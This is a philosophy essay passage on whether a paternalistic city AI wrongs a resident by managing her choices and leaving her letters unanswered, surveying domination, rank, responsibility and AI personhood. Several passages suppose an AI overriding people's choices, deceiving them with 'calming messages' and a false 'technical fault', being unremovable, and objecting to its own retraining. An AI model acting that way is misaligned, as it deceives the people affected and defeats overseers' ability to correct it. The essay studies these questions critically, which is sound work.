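Parents don't wrong a three-year-old by managing her dinner. A defender of the city AI might say that the difference between a three-year-old and a forty-year-old is slight to something far more capable than any human, so perhaps it may manage both.

This would follow if parents were entitled to manage their children because of the gap in ability between them. But a leading heart surgeon knows far more about hearts than most of her patients, and she still needs their consent to operate. Even if the parents in Darwall's example won a Nobel Prize for their work on nutrition, their daughter could still refuse the broccoli. And a three-year-old doesn't gain the right to run her own life if her parents are foolish.

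On Darwall's account, standing depends on second-personal competence, which people don't lose just because something more intelligent exists. The resident's letter is fairly good evidence that she has this competence.

A patient who merely knows less than her doctor lacks information, and the usual remedy is to tell her. The same is true of most adults in relation to a more capable AI, since an adult can generally follow at least the outline of an explanation. A small child may be unable to understand why she needs her medicine, however patiently her father explains. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without asking her, because she can't take part in the decision, but they can explain what they did when she wakes up.

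Some of the AI's reasons might still be beyond human understanding. Darwall distinguishes advice from demands. You can sensibly tell someone "Trust me" and advise him to take a medicine, even if he will never see why it works. But you can't hold him responsible for failing to act on a reason he couldn't appreciate even when you pointed it out. So if an AI's reasons exceed human understanding, it can advise people to act on them, but it can't fairly hold them accountable for refusing. The residents could still demand just as much of the AI, though an honest answer would be harder for it to give.

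The defender could ask why the threshold should lie at the level of human adults. A being with a much finer sense of fairness than ours might find our grasp of demands as crude as we find a toddler's. Darwall's argument can't rule this out. But adults make demands, judge them and apologise to one another every day, which a toddler can barely begin to do. To show that adults are like toddlers in this respect, the defender would have to name something that accountability requires and adults cannot do, and accountability doesn't require choosing doctors as well as an AI does.

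## Domination and inferiority as other explanations of the wrong

The city AI may wrong the resident because she lives under a power she cannot control, or because the arrangement ranks her below somebody. Her unanswered letter would then be only a symptom of the wrong. Philip Pettit of Princeton University has developed the idea about power since the 1990s, and Niko Kolodny of Berkeley has argued more recently for the idea about rank. If either idea explains the wrong completely, we don't need Darwall's account.

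### Power that depends on goodwill

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from the conditions for domination in Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that are open to the other.

A kind master who never interferes with his slave still dominates him, because the slave can do as he likes only if the master is willing. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts deceiving or manipulating someone about an option as interference, as well as removing or penalizing the option. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it makes people insecure in their "basic liberties", the choices that matter for flourishing in their society, such as where to live or how to manage their own affairs.

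Interference can be arbitrary without being foolish or cruel. Simpson (2017) explains in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her to return it only on a day's notice. When she makes him wait, she doesn't dominate him, because she interferes on his terms. If she made him wait because she had decided it would be good for him, she would dominate him, even though he would miss the same drinks.

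People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Feinberg used nearly the same image to describe claiming rights, but Pettit's test concerns how secure people are against interference.

On this account, the city AI dominates the resident because she can't control whether it changes her doctor. It would dominate her even if it had never made the change. Its concern for her doesn't make up for her lack of control, because she doesn't control that concern either.

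### Sparrow and the friendly master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined computers taking control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow argues that making superintelligent AI friendly, as many people who worry about it hope to do, would not be enough, because we would still be in the position of pets even if it treated us kindly.

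A friendly AI might ask people what they want and listen to them before it acted. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify its power in terms its citizens accept, and it must lose that power if they remain unconvinced. As a last resort, they can overthrow it. A friendly AI could offer justifications out of goodwill, but if it were superintelligent, it could presumably defeat any attempt to remove it.

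Sparrow argues that even if designers built an AI that never wanted to harm anyone, people would still be subject to its whims unless it were *impossible* for it to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such fixed desires would be an agent. Fixing its desires would also be risky if its idea of people's interests were wrong.

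He adds that people could not look such a machine in the eye as equals, and would have reason to pander to it as dogs do to their owners. This does not fit perfect service well. Courtiers flatter a king because flattery may change what he does, but the resident couldn't get a better doctor by smiling at a camera. Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022) makes a similar point about simpler systems, which have no moods and expect no deference.

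Sparks and Jayaram argue that replacing officials with automated systems could make people freer. A police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects has power over people in the street, even if he is fair-minded. An automated system has no will, so on Pettit's account it cannot dominate anyone. But it could still carry out somebody else's will, as a bank's loan software does. Sparks and Jayaram therefore want citizens' representatives to install such systems, citizens to be able to contest the decisions, and the decisions to be based only on considerations that everyone can accept.

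That may be true of a traffic camera, but it is harder to say that the city AI has no will. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them, and the city AI seems to qualify. He also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power. A system that plans around its own ability to change appointments may meet that condition too.

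If it doesn't, the republican can still complain about the people behind it. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social media algorithms give companies power over users that nobody can hold them accountable for. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted adverts don't spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour because of what the algorithm could do, even if it does nothing.

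### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's argument in steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want to be free should not want to be under anything's domination.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in our choices, so anyone who should not want domination should not want such an AI to exist.
4. We should therefore not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

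Luck then puts God in place of the AI. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and for that reason perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, even if he never did. The argument would therefore imply that we should not want God to exist, which will surprise many people who accepted the argument about AI.

Luck finds no difference between God and the AI that would exempt God from the same objection. God's goodness is like the AI's friendliness, a good motive that people don't control. God might consult people, but they couldn't overthrow him. God can't form wicked desires, but people don't normally deny that he is an agent on that ground, and Luck observes that most of us can't want to torture a child for fun either. People also couldn't look God in the eye as an equal.

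People who are happy to wish that God didn't exist can accept all this and keep Sparrow's conclusion. Darwall's argument about God doesn't help them decide, because it is about God's authority, while Luck's is about God's power.

Luck himself rejects the premise that we should want to be free, at least if that means as free as possible. He describes two futures in which new technology corrupts humanity, and humanity decides to attack other civilisations to protect its luxury. In one, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", or as free as possible under an agent that interferes only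 when that is right.

He supports this with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy. He doesn't claim that adults resemble children, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

The two futures show that preventing an atrocity can be worth a loss of freedom, but in the resident's case nobody is attacking anyone. A power to stop massacres doesn't have to include a power to change her doctor for her own good. Luck must also assume that his ideal agent would interfere in such matters only when it was right to, but the resident disputes that it ever would be right.

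He also doesn't say how the AI in his better future treats the people it stops. It might tell them that it had disabled their weapons and why, and listen to their objections. Or it might disable the weapons, blame a technical fault, and send everyone calming messages until they lost interest in the war. Both approaches would prevent the massacre, but only the first would treat the people being stopped as entitled to an answer.

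### Kolodny and the complaint about rank

Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that many familiar political ideas rest on a claim against inferiority. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, describes this as a claim that natural persons have against being set beneath other natural persons. Differences in power, authority and regard can all set one person beneath another, and caste and bondage are the extreme cases.

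A difference is less objectionable if something "tempers" it. An employee has less to complain about if her boss can give her orders only at work and she can easily leave. Kolodny thinks tempering matters for the state too, because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". People cannot easily leave the state, so he relies on other factors there. For example, officials should have no more discretion than their jobs require, and citizens should have equal influence over them.

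Kolodny also thinks that inferiority explains objections to paternalism. The parents in the broccoli case might be treating their daughter as someone beneath them. This explanation is close to Darwall's, except that the wrong is their ranking her below themselves rather than their failure to recognise a demand.

Kolodny thinks Pettit's theory implies that domination is everywhere, an objection Simpson had also made. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with him, but any two together are. If the slave is free only as long as they don't join forces against him, then the masters dominate him. But people anywhere could join forces against someone, so it seems that everybody is always dominated. An AI with power over us would then be only one of many masters.

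Pettit replies, in a 2026 draft for a seminar at New York University, by distinguishing an agent that can already interfere with you from the mere possibility that such an agent might form. For example, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists. This reply doesn't help defend a superintelligent AI, which would be a single agent that already had the power to interfere.

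Pettit argues that his ideal and Kolodny's are different. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and culture give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit thinks that if Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted this power, he would still dominate Nora but, on Kolodny's account, would no longer subordinate her. On this reading, subordination requires the people involved to register the difference in power through what they do or feel. That may be too strong, because according to Valliere, in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Kolodny thinks that inferiority nobody has recognised could still be objectionable, though he calls the possibility exotic.

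### Standing beneath a machine

Kolodny restricts claims against inferiority to relations between natural persons. He thinks ranking an individual below a collective body is a kind of category mistake, and says much the same about ranking one below an artificial person. If he is right, the resident cannot be inferior to the city AI, however much power it has over her. If nobody controlled the AI and it treated all residents alike, she would have no complaint about it under Kolodny's theory. Sparks and Jayaram similarly see an advantage of automation in that it need not create a new social hierarchy.

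The theory becomes relevant again if some people control the system or get better treatment from it. For instance, its owners might be able to change its goals, or the mayor might get real replies to his letters while everyone else gets calming messages. The resident would then stand below other people and could complain about that.

Whether the restriction to natural persons is justified depends on why inferiority is bad. Sharp objects that Kolodny never says which interest these claims protect. Kolodny suggests that our dislike of inferiority descends from the pecking orders of other social animals, which would explain why we most readily notice rank among human beings. But this explains a feeling without showing which relations are wrong. If inferiority is bad because it damages people's sense of their own worth, a machine that everyone treated as their superior might do the same damage.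 But if it is bad because someone else has taken a place above you in a human community, a machine outside the community cannot do that.

An AI that was a person would be a harder case. It would not be a *natural* person, but if people lived and worked with it as a member of their community, the fact that somebody had built it would seem an odd reason to deny that it could outrank them.

### Four cases

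Four AI systems show where the complaints differ.

| System | Does it dominate people? | Does it put anyone beneath another person? | Does it leave people without an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that answers fully | Yes | Only if particular people control or benefit from it | No |
| Weak app that manages and never answers | Barely | Barely | Yes |
| Powerful AI that never interferes | Yes | Only if particular people control it | Not until someone makes a demand of it |
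| AI that cannot act against people but explains nothing | No | Depends on who controls it | Yes, unless they can overrule it or someone else answers |

The powerful AI that answers fully is the same as the city AI, except that it treats the resident's letter as a claim and answers it. Nobody could force it to keep doing this, so Sparrow would still call it the resident's master. But the resident could no longer complain that nobody answers her.

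Such a system may be impossible to build if its reasoning goes far beyond ours. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) distinguishes opacity, where people lack access to a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where human minds could not follow the reasoning even with full access. Better tools might fix opacity, but if the reasoning were incomprehensible, the resident would be unable to judge the answer she got, even if the AI was completely honest.

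The weak app is the health assistant described earlier. The woman can delete it, which gives her most of the control that Pettit asks for and makes any difference in rank easy to escape. She still has a small complaint, because the app treats her objection as data. Hamilton might say that the app does dominate her, since he describes republican freedom as freedom from unaccountable power. That brings domination closer to the resident's complaint. But by accountability he mainly means that people have some power over the companies, and she could have that power without anyone giving her a reason.

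Imagine an AI that could take control of every computer in the country but only publishes weather forecasts. On Pettit's account, it dominates everyone, provided it is aware of what it could do. Luck would probably deny that this is a reason to wish it gone, since he finds it suspect to wish away a benevolent alien civilisation with similar powers. The AI has not yet ignored any demand. But people could ask it to give up its power, or at least to say what it would do with it, and they plausibly have the standing to ask that of anything that could take over their hospitals. If it kept publishing forecasts without replying, they would have Darwall's complaint as well as Pettit's.

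COMPAS, a real tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is somewhat like the silent AI. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing but required warnings about its limitations. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, COMPAS could inform a sentence but not determine it, and its developer kept its workings secret. The judge controlled the tool but could not have told a defendant how it reached his score. She could still give him her own reasons for the sentence, so he was not left entirely without an answer.

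It matters a great deal who can overrule the city AI. If the resident could overrule it about her doctor, it would comply with her demands, and its silence would matter no more than a thermostat's. If only the city council could overrule it, she would need an answer from the council. Pettit would probably insist on one in practice, since he wants citizens to be able to contest decisions in the courts, in the media and in the streets. But his test for a fair system requires only that people who dislike a decision have good reason to see it as tough luck and not as the result of ill will. A properly run lottery for doctors could pass that test even if nobody told the losers anything.

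### Whether the complaint reduces to one of the others

Suppose two neighbours are equally rich, well connected and protected by the law. Each treats the other's complaints about the fence as moods to wait out, and gets what he wants by working out when the other is in a good temper. Neither dominates or ranks below the other, yet each can reasonably complain that the other never answers him. This suggests that the complaint is not just about domination or inferiority.

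A republican could reply that the city is different, because an answer has little value if the AI could stop giving it at any time. This has some force, since people who depend on a system for their doctors want to know that it will still respond to them next year. But the two complaints call for different remedies. Simpson reports that, on Pettit's view, only external checks remove domination, and even a sincere moral commitment is not enough. Darwall wants the other party to be able to respond because the demand is legitimate. An AI that replied solely to avoid being switched off would satisfy Pettit better than Darwall. The reverse is usually true of friends, who answer each other without being forced to.

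Kolodny's account could explain more of the complaint. One of his tempering factors is that officials are accountable to citizens, who are not accountable to officials in the same way. Failing to answer might therefore be wrong because it leaves a hierarchy untempered. This explains much of the wrong when an official ignores a citizen, but it doesn't explain the case of the neighbours, or the case of the city AI if no person stands above the resident.

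Still, much of the weight of her complaint probably comes from the system's power. If the neighbour ignores her, she can turn to someone else, but in the city every letter goes to the same AI. The complaints may also share a cause when an AI is far more capable than the people overseeing it. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to testify before legislators who can replace its leaders. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that with a radically more capable AI, such checks would fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge what the AI is doing. People who could not judge its reasons would have trouble both holding it to account and controlling it.

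## Whether an AI can be called to account, and who is at fault if it cannot

The resident can complain that nobody answers her only if somebody could. The city AI could answer her only if it has second-personal competence, the ability to recognise a legitimate demand and act on it because it is legitimate.

If the AI lacks that competence, it cannot deny the resident's standing, and she seems to have nobody to complain against. If it has the competence, it owes her an answer. But Darwall's argument gives the same basic authority to everyone who is competent, so she owes the AI answers too, and it seems able to make complaints against her.

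### A horse among the senators

According to legend, the Roman emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul. As van der Rijt and colleagues tell it, he also wanted to force the senators to heed the horse's "opinions". Although a horse can't insult anyone, the senators would be acting as if Incitatus had authority over them when he couldn't recognise their authority in return. Van der Rijt and colleagues regard this one-sided acknowledgement as a kind of submission, and think people debase themselves in a milder way when they treat a chatbot as a moral agent.

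They discuss four uses of chatbots. In each, what matters is how much the user takes for granted about the chatbot.

| Use | Harmless | Demeaning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information and automating tasks | Asking for the weather in Oslo | Asking which sources on the Middle East are reliable |
| Helpdesk | Getting a link to rebook a flight | Making a complaint |
| Advice | Looking up how other people handled a similar problem | Accepting the chatbot's own view of a family quarrel |
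| Companionship | Hardly anything | Treating the chatbot as a friend or partner |

Asking a chatbot for a forecast assumes no more than using a cash machine does. Asking it which sources are reliable assumes that it can judge reliability, which van der Rijt and colleagues deny. They accept that companion chatbots may relieve loneliness, but they think that someone who puts her interests above her dignity fails to respect herself.

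The helpdesk case is the closest to the resident's. Someone who complains wants a remedy, such as a refund, and a sincere acknowledgement that a wrong has occurred. A chatbot can issue the refund and print an apology, but on this view the apology expresses no attitude. Human staff often recite company policy mechanically too, but they can mean what they say, and some of them do.

Van der Rijt and colleagues accept the usual view that something outside the moral community cannot offend anyone's dignity, so they blame the users' lack of self-respect and not the machine. By this reasoning, the resident demeaned herself by writing to the system as if it could answer her. That is a harsh verdict, because she had nowhere else to write.

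Van der Rijt and colleagues' own example suggests that the fault lies with whoever compels the deference. If senators defer to a horse because Caligula might otherwise have them killed, most of us would say that Caligula has humiliated them. The paper also mentions that companies lure or pressure people into using chatbots, and it imagines a workplace where staff have to ask the cafeteria fridge nicely to keep their food fresh. The managers who wrote that policy belong to the moral community, so they can offend their employees' dignity in the ordinary way. The argument is weaker without such pressure, since a father who says "please" to a voice assistant because his children are listening isn't submitting to it.

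### Whether language models respond to moral reasons

The argument also assumes that chatbots cannot respond to moral reasons. Van der Rijt and colleagues, writing in early 2025, mainly rely on what they call the dominant view, that language models have no beliefs, emotions or moral attitudes.

Language models have given respectable answers to moral questions for some time. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) mentions a 2023 study that gave GPT-4 a psychological test of moral development and placed it in the range of a graduate student. But a dishonest accountant could pass the same test, and Dai points out that answering a hypothetical dilemma implies nothing about how a system would act.

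Dai applies three conditions that Christian List and Philip Pettit set for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. Dai allows that a language model might meet all three for the text it produces, but doubts that it controls much else. This doubt is less convincing now, because *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes AI agents that use tools and pursue long tasks without continuous human guidance, and the city AI would control thousands of appointments. It is harder to establish whether such systems can judge demands and act on their judgement.

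To give someone its actual reasons, a system also needs some access to how it reached its decision. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reviews experiments on this. In one, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and measured whether this affected what the model reported about itself. Lindsey found a limited and very unreliable ability to report such changes. In other experiments, models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that tendency when asked.

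Fenoglio denies that better results of this kind could ever show that a model is accountable. On this view, accountability is a position in a practice where people challenge each other's claims and face sanctions, and no ability can put a system in that position. This would explain why a system wouldn't become answerable to anyone even by reporting on itself with perfect accuracy. But it fits badly with Darwall's claim that nobody can bestow equal dignity. Slave societies often gave slaves no position from which to challenge their owners, but slaves could still make and judge legitimate demands. If that competence was enough in their case, we need some other reason why it could never be enough for a machine. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

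Yang and colleagues' finding that small models often abandoned correct answers when users disputed them is more relevant, because a competent person can tell a sound objection from mere persistence. A direct test would vary whether users were entitled to what they demanded separately from how angry they were. Half the users would be entitled, and both halves would include polite and furious people. A competent system would respond according to entitlement, regardless of anger. None of these experiments did this, and even a system that passed might only be reproducing patterns from its training text.

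Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take the possibility of artificial persons seriously, but they think today's agents lack the capacities to be persons and expect that engineers would have to build those capacities in deliberately. Van der Rijt and colleagues are therefore probably right about current systems, though the evidence is indirect and may not hold for later ones.

### Who is at fault

If the AI can't answer a resident's complaint, the complaint may be sound but directed at the wrong party. The developers built a system that treats protests only as data. The city council installed it without employing anyone to read the letters. The clinic manager, who used to decide which doctor people saw, let the software decide instead.

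Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, argue that when an AI merely extends its programmers' will, the programmers are to blame. But sometimes nobody could have predicted or explained what a system did, and its makers weren't negligent. Smith and Vickers accept that this leaves a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is to blame for the harm.

This gap is narrower for the resident than for someone run over by a self-driving car. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the system would move her in particular to a different doctor, but anyone who read the design could have predicted that it would leave every letter unanswered. The council seems to bear most of the fault, because it owed residents answers before it bought the system, and the purchase did not end that obligation. The developers share the fault if they sold the system as a replacement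 for the complaints office.

Dai also recommends asking whether the people behind the machine made their decisions through a legitimate political process. Someone who dislikes the result of an election may still have agreed to settle the matter by voting. The council can't tell residents it never consulted that they agreed to how the decision was made.

Some people worry that blaming machines will let their makers escape blame, and the evidence is mixed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people who blamed AI systems for a harm also blamed the developers more. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but no more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

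These studies show whom people blame, but that may not be who is at fault. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, cite evidence that users of the companion app Replika suffered measurable harm to their mental health when the company changed their companions' personalities. Those users may have felt that a friend had turned on them, but the company had made the change and was the one that could have explained why.

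### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing a grave decision to an AI can wrong someone even if the AI decides exactly as a human expert would have. Susienka thinks a man sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for his particular life and takes responsibility for it, which she calls bearing the moral weight. A judge who reads out a computer's sentence doesn't bear that weight, even if the sentence is correct.

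Susienka focuses on people such as judges and doctors, who already have duties to the person in front of them. She thinks outsourcing decisions is bad for these professionals too. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself is more likely to keep asking whether the law should be so harsh. Citizens who leave such decisions to AI may lose their sense of responsibility for their society, which Susienka, following the philosopher John Dewey, considers vital to democracy. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

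Having a human approve the AI's decisions may not be enough. An official who has to sign 240 of them in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and her employer will want an explanation if she overrules many. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Susienka adds that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, has often been used on its own in practice, although it was not intended to be.

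Part of her case seems too strong. She objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, and says that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. But good doctors also rely on what happened to earlier patients, and they should. A patient can fairly ask that somebody check whether he differs from them in a way that matters.

Bearing the weight of a decision is also different from answering for it. One judge might lie awake for a week over a sentence and then refuse to tell the defendant her reasons. Another might sleep well after listening to the defendant's objections and replying honestly to each. Susienka relies on Darwall's 1977 account of recognition respect, which the first judge arguably satisfies without answering the defendant. The resident would be better off with the second judge. Still, a man facing life in prison would have reason to be disturbed if his judge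 looked bored, and he might reasonably want a judge who both bears the weight of the decision and answers for it.

### When nobody is left to address

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* imagines an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be no person to hold responsible. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owners are out of reach. A court could similarly seize an AI's money or "arrest" its software.

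This would help someone who had lost money, but it wouldn't answer the resident. A creditor can be paid from the sale of a ship even though the ship can't consider his claim. The paper calls an entity "addressable" if people can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. Something could meet all these conditions without being able to judge a demand.

Suppose the city AI is still running after everyone who set it up has died. The resident could blame them for leaving her with nobody to complain to, since they must have known they would die, but they couldn't reply. If today's council can switch the system off, or pay a clerk to investigate what it does, the council is responsible for choosing not to. Her complaint is like one about the weather only if nobody alive can do anything about the system, and even then other people put her in that position.

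### Whether the target of resentment needs feelings

An AI that could understand demands and act on them might be a proper target of resentment. Smith and Vickers derive two conditions for this from Strawson's account, as the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi interprets it. The first is that people must be disposed to resent or thank the AI. This is not enough by itself, since a man who resents his coffee table after hitting his knee on it does not make the table responsible. The AI must also actually have the capacities that members of the moral community ordinarily have. These include the ability to have reactive attitudes, to see other people's reactive attitudes as demands for a certain kind of treatment, and to respond to those demands.

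Smith and Vickers conclude that an AI without an inner life can't be responsible, however well it imitates people. In Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, an AI assistant called Winston arranges its owner's public assassination to get his big announcement the most attention. Winston can plan a murder but has no empathy, so on this account it is exempt from blame, as psychopaths are. Such machines wouldn't become responsible by becoming widespread, either. Smith and Vickers point out that even if 55% of the world's population were three or younger, it wouldn't be appropriate to blame a three-year-old for murder.

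Smith and Vickers require emotion because they think it is part of what a reactive attitude is. That seems right about the person who feels resentment, but it isn't obvious that the target of the resentment must feel anything. The resident wants whoever moved her to consider her objection, give his reasons, and put things right if he was wrong. A clinic manager with hardly any emotional life could do all that. One might reply that he must also be able to blame himself, as Darwall's argument requires, and that without any pang of guilt he would only be recording his fault. But people often accept that they were wrong and owe someone something without feeling much guilt, for example when they realise they forgot to return a book.

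Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that even full personhood doesn't require feelings. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person, for political purposes, is anyone with two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair principles and act from them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that a system without any experiences could in principle have both.

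This avoids having to find out whether a machine is conscious. Smith and Vickers respond to that difficulty by noting that we hold our neighbours responsible even though we can't look inside them either. But a neighbour's apology is better evidence of remorse than a chatbot's, because the neighbour didn't learn to apologise by predicting the text of millions of other people's apologies.

*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) holds instead that two parties can have duties to each other only if they can share reasons and imagine exchanging roles, which requires some shared basic constitution. On this view, an AI that can never fall ill might be unable to owe a patient anything. The condition seems too demanding if a shared constitution means shared vulnerabilities. A man born unable to feel pain can still understand that he should get off your foot, because he can see that the foot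 is yours and knows what it is to have claims of his own.

### Claims an AI might have

Darwall's argument implies that if the resident can properly demand an answer from the AI, the AI can also make demands of her. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar result from Rawls. An AI with both of Rawls's moral powers would be a "self-authenticating source of valid claims", whose claims count without anyone else having to vouch for them.

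They see four possible responses. We could add sentience to Rawls's requirements, reject his conception of a person, give artificial persons the same rights as human ones, or accept them as persons and rethink what persons owe each other. They tentatively prefer the last, because artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to keep existing, and why they cooperate. For example, an AI that could make a thousand copies of itself couldn't expect a thousand votes.

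Some claims would carry over more easily. If the AI had refused the resident's request and honestly told her why, it could object to her telling the council that it had never replied. It could also ask the council to justify a plan to retrain it because its answers were unwelcome. The council might have a good reason, such as the AI having been wrong about hundreds of patients.

If a council tried to remedy the resident's complaint by ordering a system that could answer people, it might find that it had acquired a worker with standing of its own, who was unpaid and could not leave. The developers could train the system not to mind, but they would then be managing it much as it had managed the resident.

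One could resist this conclusion with Gary Watson's objection that Darwall's premises don't establish equal authority. The AI might then be entitled to a justification without being an equal source of demands. But if the resident's standing rests on the same argument, the objection weakens her standing too. She could rely instead on the worth that Kant thought all persons have, but we would then need to ask whether a machine could have it too.

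*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* offers another solution by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer and can separate. A ship can be liable for damage without having any rights. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and the local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor that has already fulfilled its duty by existing. These examples show that the law can separate rights from responsibilities, and that this can be useful. They don't show that it would be fair to give responsibilities without rights to someone who could understand the arrangement and object to it, as a competent AI could.

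Pasandi and Pasandi would give AI systems some moral consideration because of people's relationships with them, without first proving anything about the systems' inner states. They cite an experiment with 1,163 participants in which people were more willing to give an AI moral consideration if it had a body, behaved helpfully, made its own decisions or expressed emotion. A faceless city AI would have no body and express no emotion, however well it understood demands, while a cuddly robot might do both without understanding anything. People's sympathies are therefore a poor guide to who can make demands or answer them. Moral consideration is also different from authority, since we owe consideration to dogs, who can't hold us to account.

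### Companies and states

Companies seem to be answerable without having feelings or dignity, which would make them a counterexample to both parts of the dilemma. Smith and Vickers discuss the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's argument that people resent companies themselves, not only the people who run them. Many people blamed the tobacco companies for lying about cigarettes, and BP for its oil spill. Blaming a group differs from blaming an individual, since people sometimes blame one member of Congress for a vote but not the rest of the caucus. Tollefsen thinks resenting or blaming a group can be appropriate because groups have procedures for gathering information, deliberating and deciding together, which let them respond to moral criticism.

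States can answer people in this way too, though few would conclude that BP or the Department of Transport has the dignity of a person. An organisation can respond to a demand because the people in it can. When a company sincerely apologises, somebody there has recognised that it did wrong. An organisation's competence comes at least partly from its members, so it is little evidence of what a machine with no members can do. Smith and Vickers also deny that AI systems have so far met Tollefsen's conditions.

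A city could answer its residents even if its AI understood nothing about demands, provided that people read the residents' letters and had the power to act on them. Suppose, for comparison, that a hospital replaces the twenty staff in its complaints office with software, one by one. The last one left can still read a letter, decide that the patient is right and have his treatment changed. But if she has time to read only one letter in 500, most letters never reach a person. After she retires, the hospital can still answer its patients if its board investigates complaints and acts on what it finds.

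### Understanding a demand without being moved by it

The city AI might be very good at recognising legitimate demands and still not care about them. Suppose it could read ten thousand letters and predict with 99% accuracy which complaints a fair panel would uphold. It might even use these predictions, if people with good grounds for complaint took longer to calm down, but it would never do anything *because* a demand was legitimate.

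This system is therefore not competent by Darwall's standard, and Smith and Vickers would exempt it from blame along with psychopaths. But it seems odd to compare either the system or a psychopath to the weather. A psychopath may know that his victims are objecting and that other people think they are entitled to object, and his victims usually feel wronged, whereas nobody feels wronged by hail. If understanding is enough to make someone blameworthy, the AI knowingly denies the resident's standing after all.

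Exempting someone from blame doesn't settle what we owe him. We don't think we may lie to psychopaths or experiment on them whenever it suits us. Similarly, an AI that couldn't properly answer for what it did might still have some claims on us, but they would have to be based on something other than the competence it lacks.

An important difference between the psychopath and the AI is that nobody designed the psychopath to be unmoved by other people's demands. If a system cannot tell a legitimate demand from a tantrum, its developer can say that the technology isn't good enough yet. The developer loses that excuse if the system identifies legitimate demands and then ignores them, because it could at least have been built to forward those letters to a person. The better such a system understands the resident's letter, the stronger her complaint against its developer, whether or not she can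 ever have a complaint against the system itself.

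## What answering a demand takes, and how much of it exists today

Whether anyone answers the resident depends on what happens after her forwarded letter reaches a clerk. The clerk can still file it unread or send her a standard apology.

### Steps that are easy to fake

Suppose the city council opens an office for objections to the AI's decisions, and the resident's letter about her doctor arrives there. To answer her, the office has to:

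1. receive the letter, which means getting it to someone who can act on it;
2. treat it as a claim, by considering whether she was entitled to object;
3. do what she asks, or give her the reasons that actually moved the decision;
4. admit any wrong and put it right;
5. accept that somebody else can overrule the office if it gets the case wrong.

Friends can answer each other without the last step, but the office judges complaints about its own council's system, and the resident can't take her complaint anywhere else.

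| Step | Real version | Imitation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | A clerk who can change the appointment reads the letter | An automatic receipt goes out and nobody opens the letter | Ask something only a reader could answer |
| Treat as a claim | The clerk checks whether the choice of doctor was the resident's | Software rates how angry she is | Compare calm and angry people with the same case |
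| Comply or give reasons | The office tells her that a sicker patient needed the place, and that was why | The office sends the same sentence because it satisfies most people | See whether the decision changes when the stated reason doesn't apply |
| Admit and repair | The office admits it should have asked her, and asks the next person | It is "sorry you feel this way" and encloses a voucher | See what happens to the next person |
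| Accept being overruled | A panel can give her the old doctor back | A panel runs the same software again | Check whether the panel catches known mistakes |

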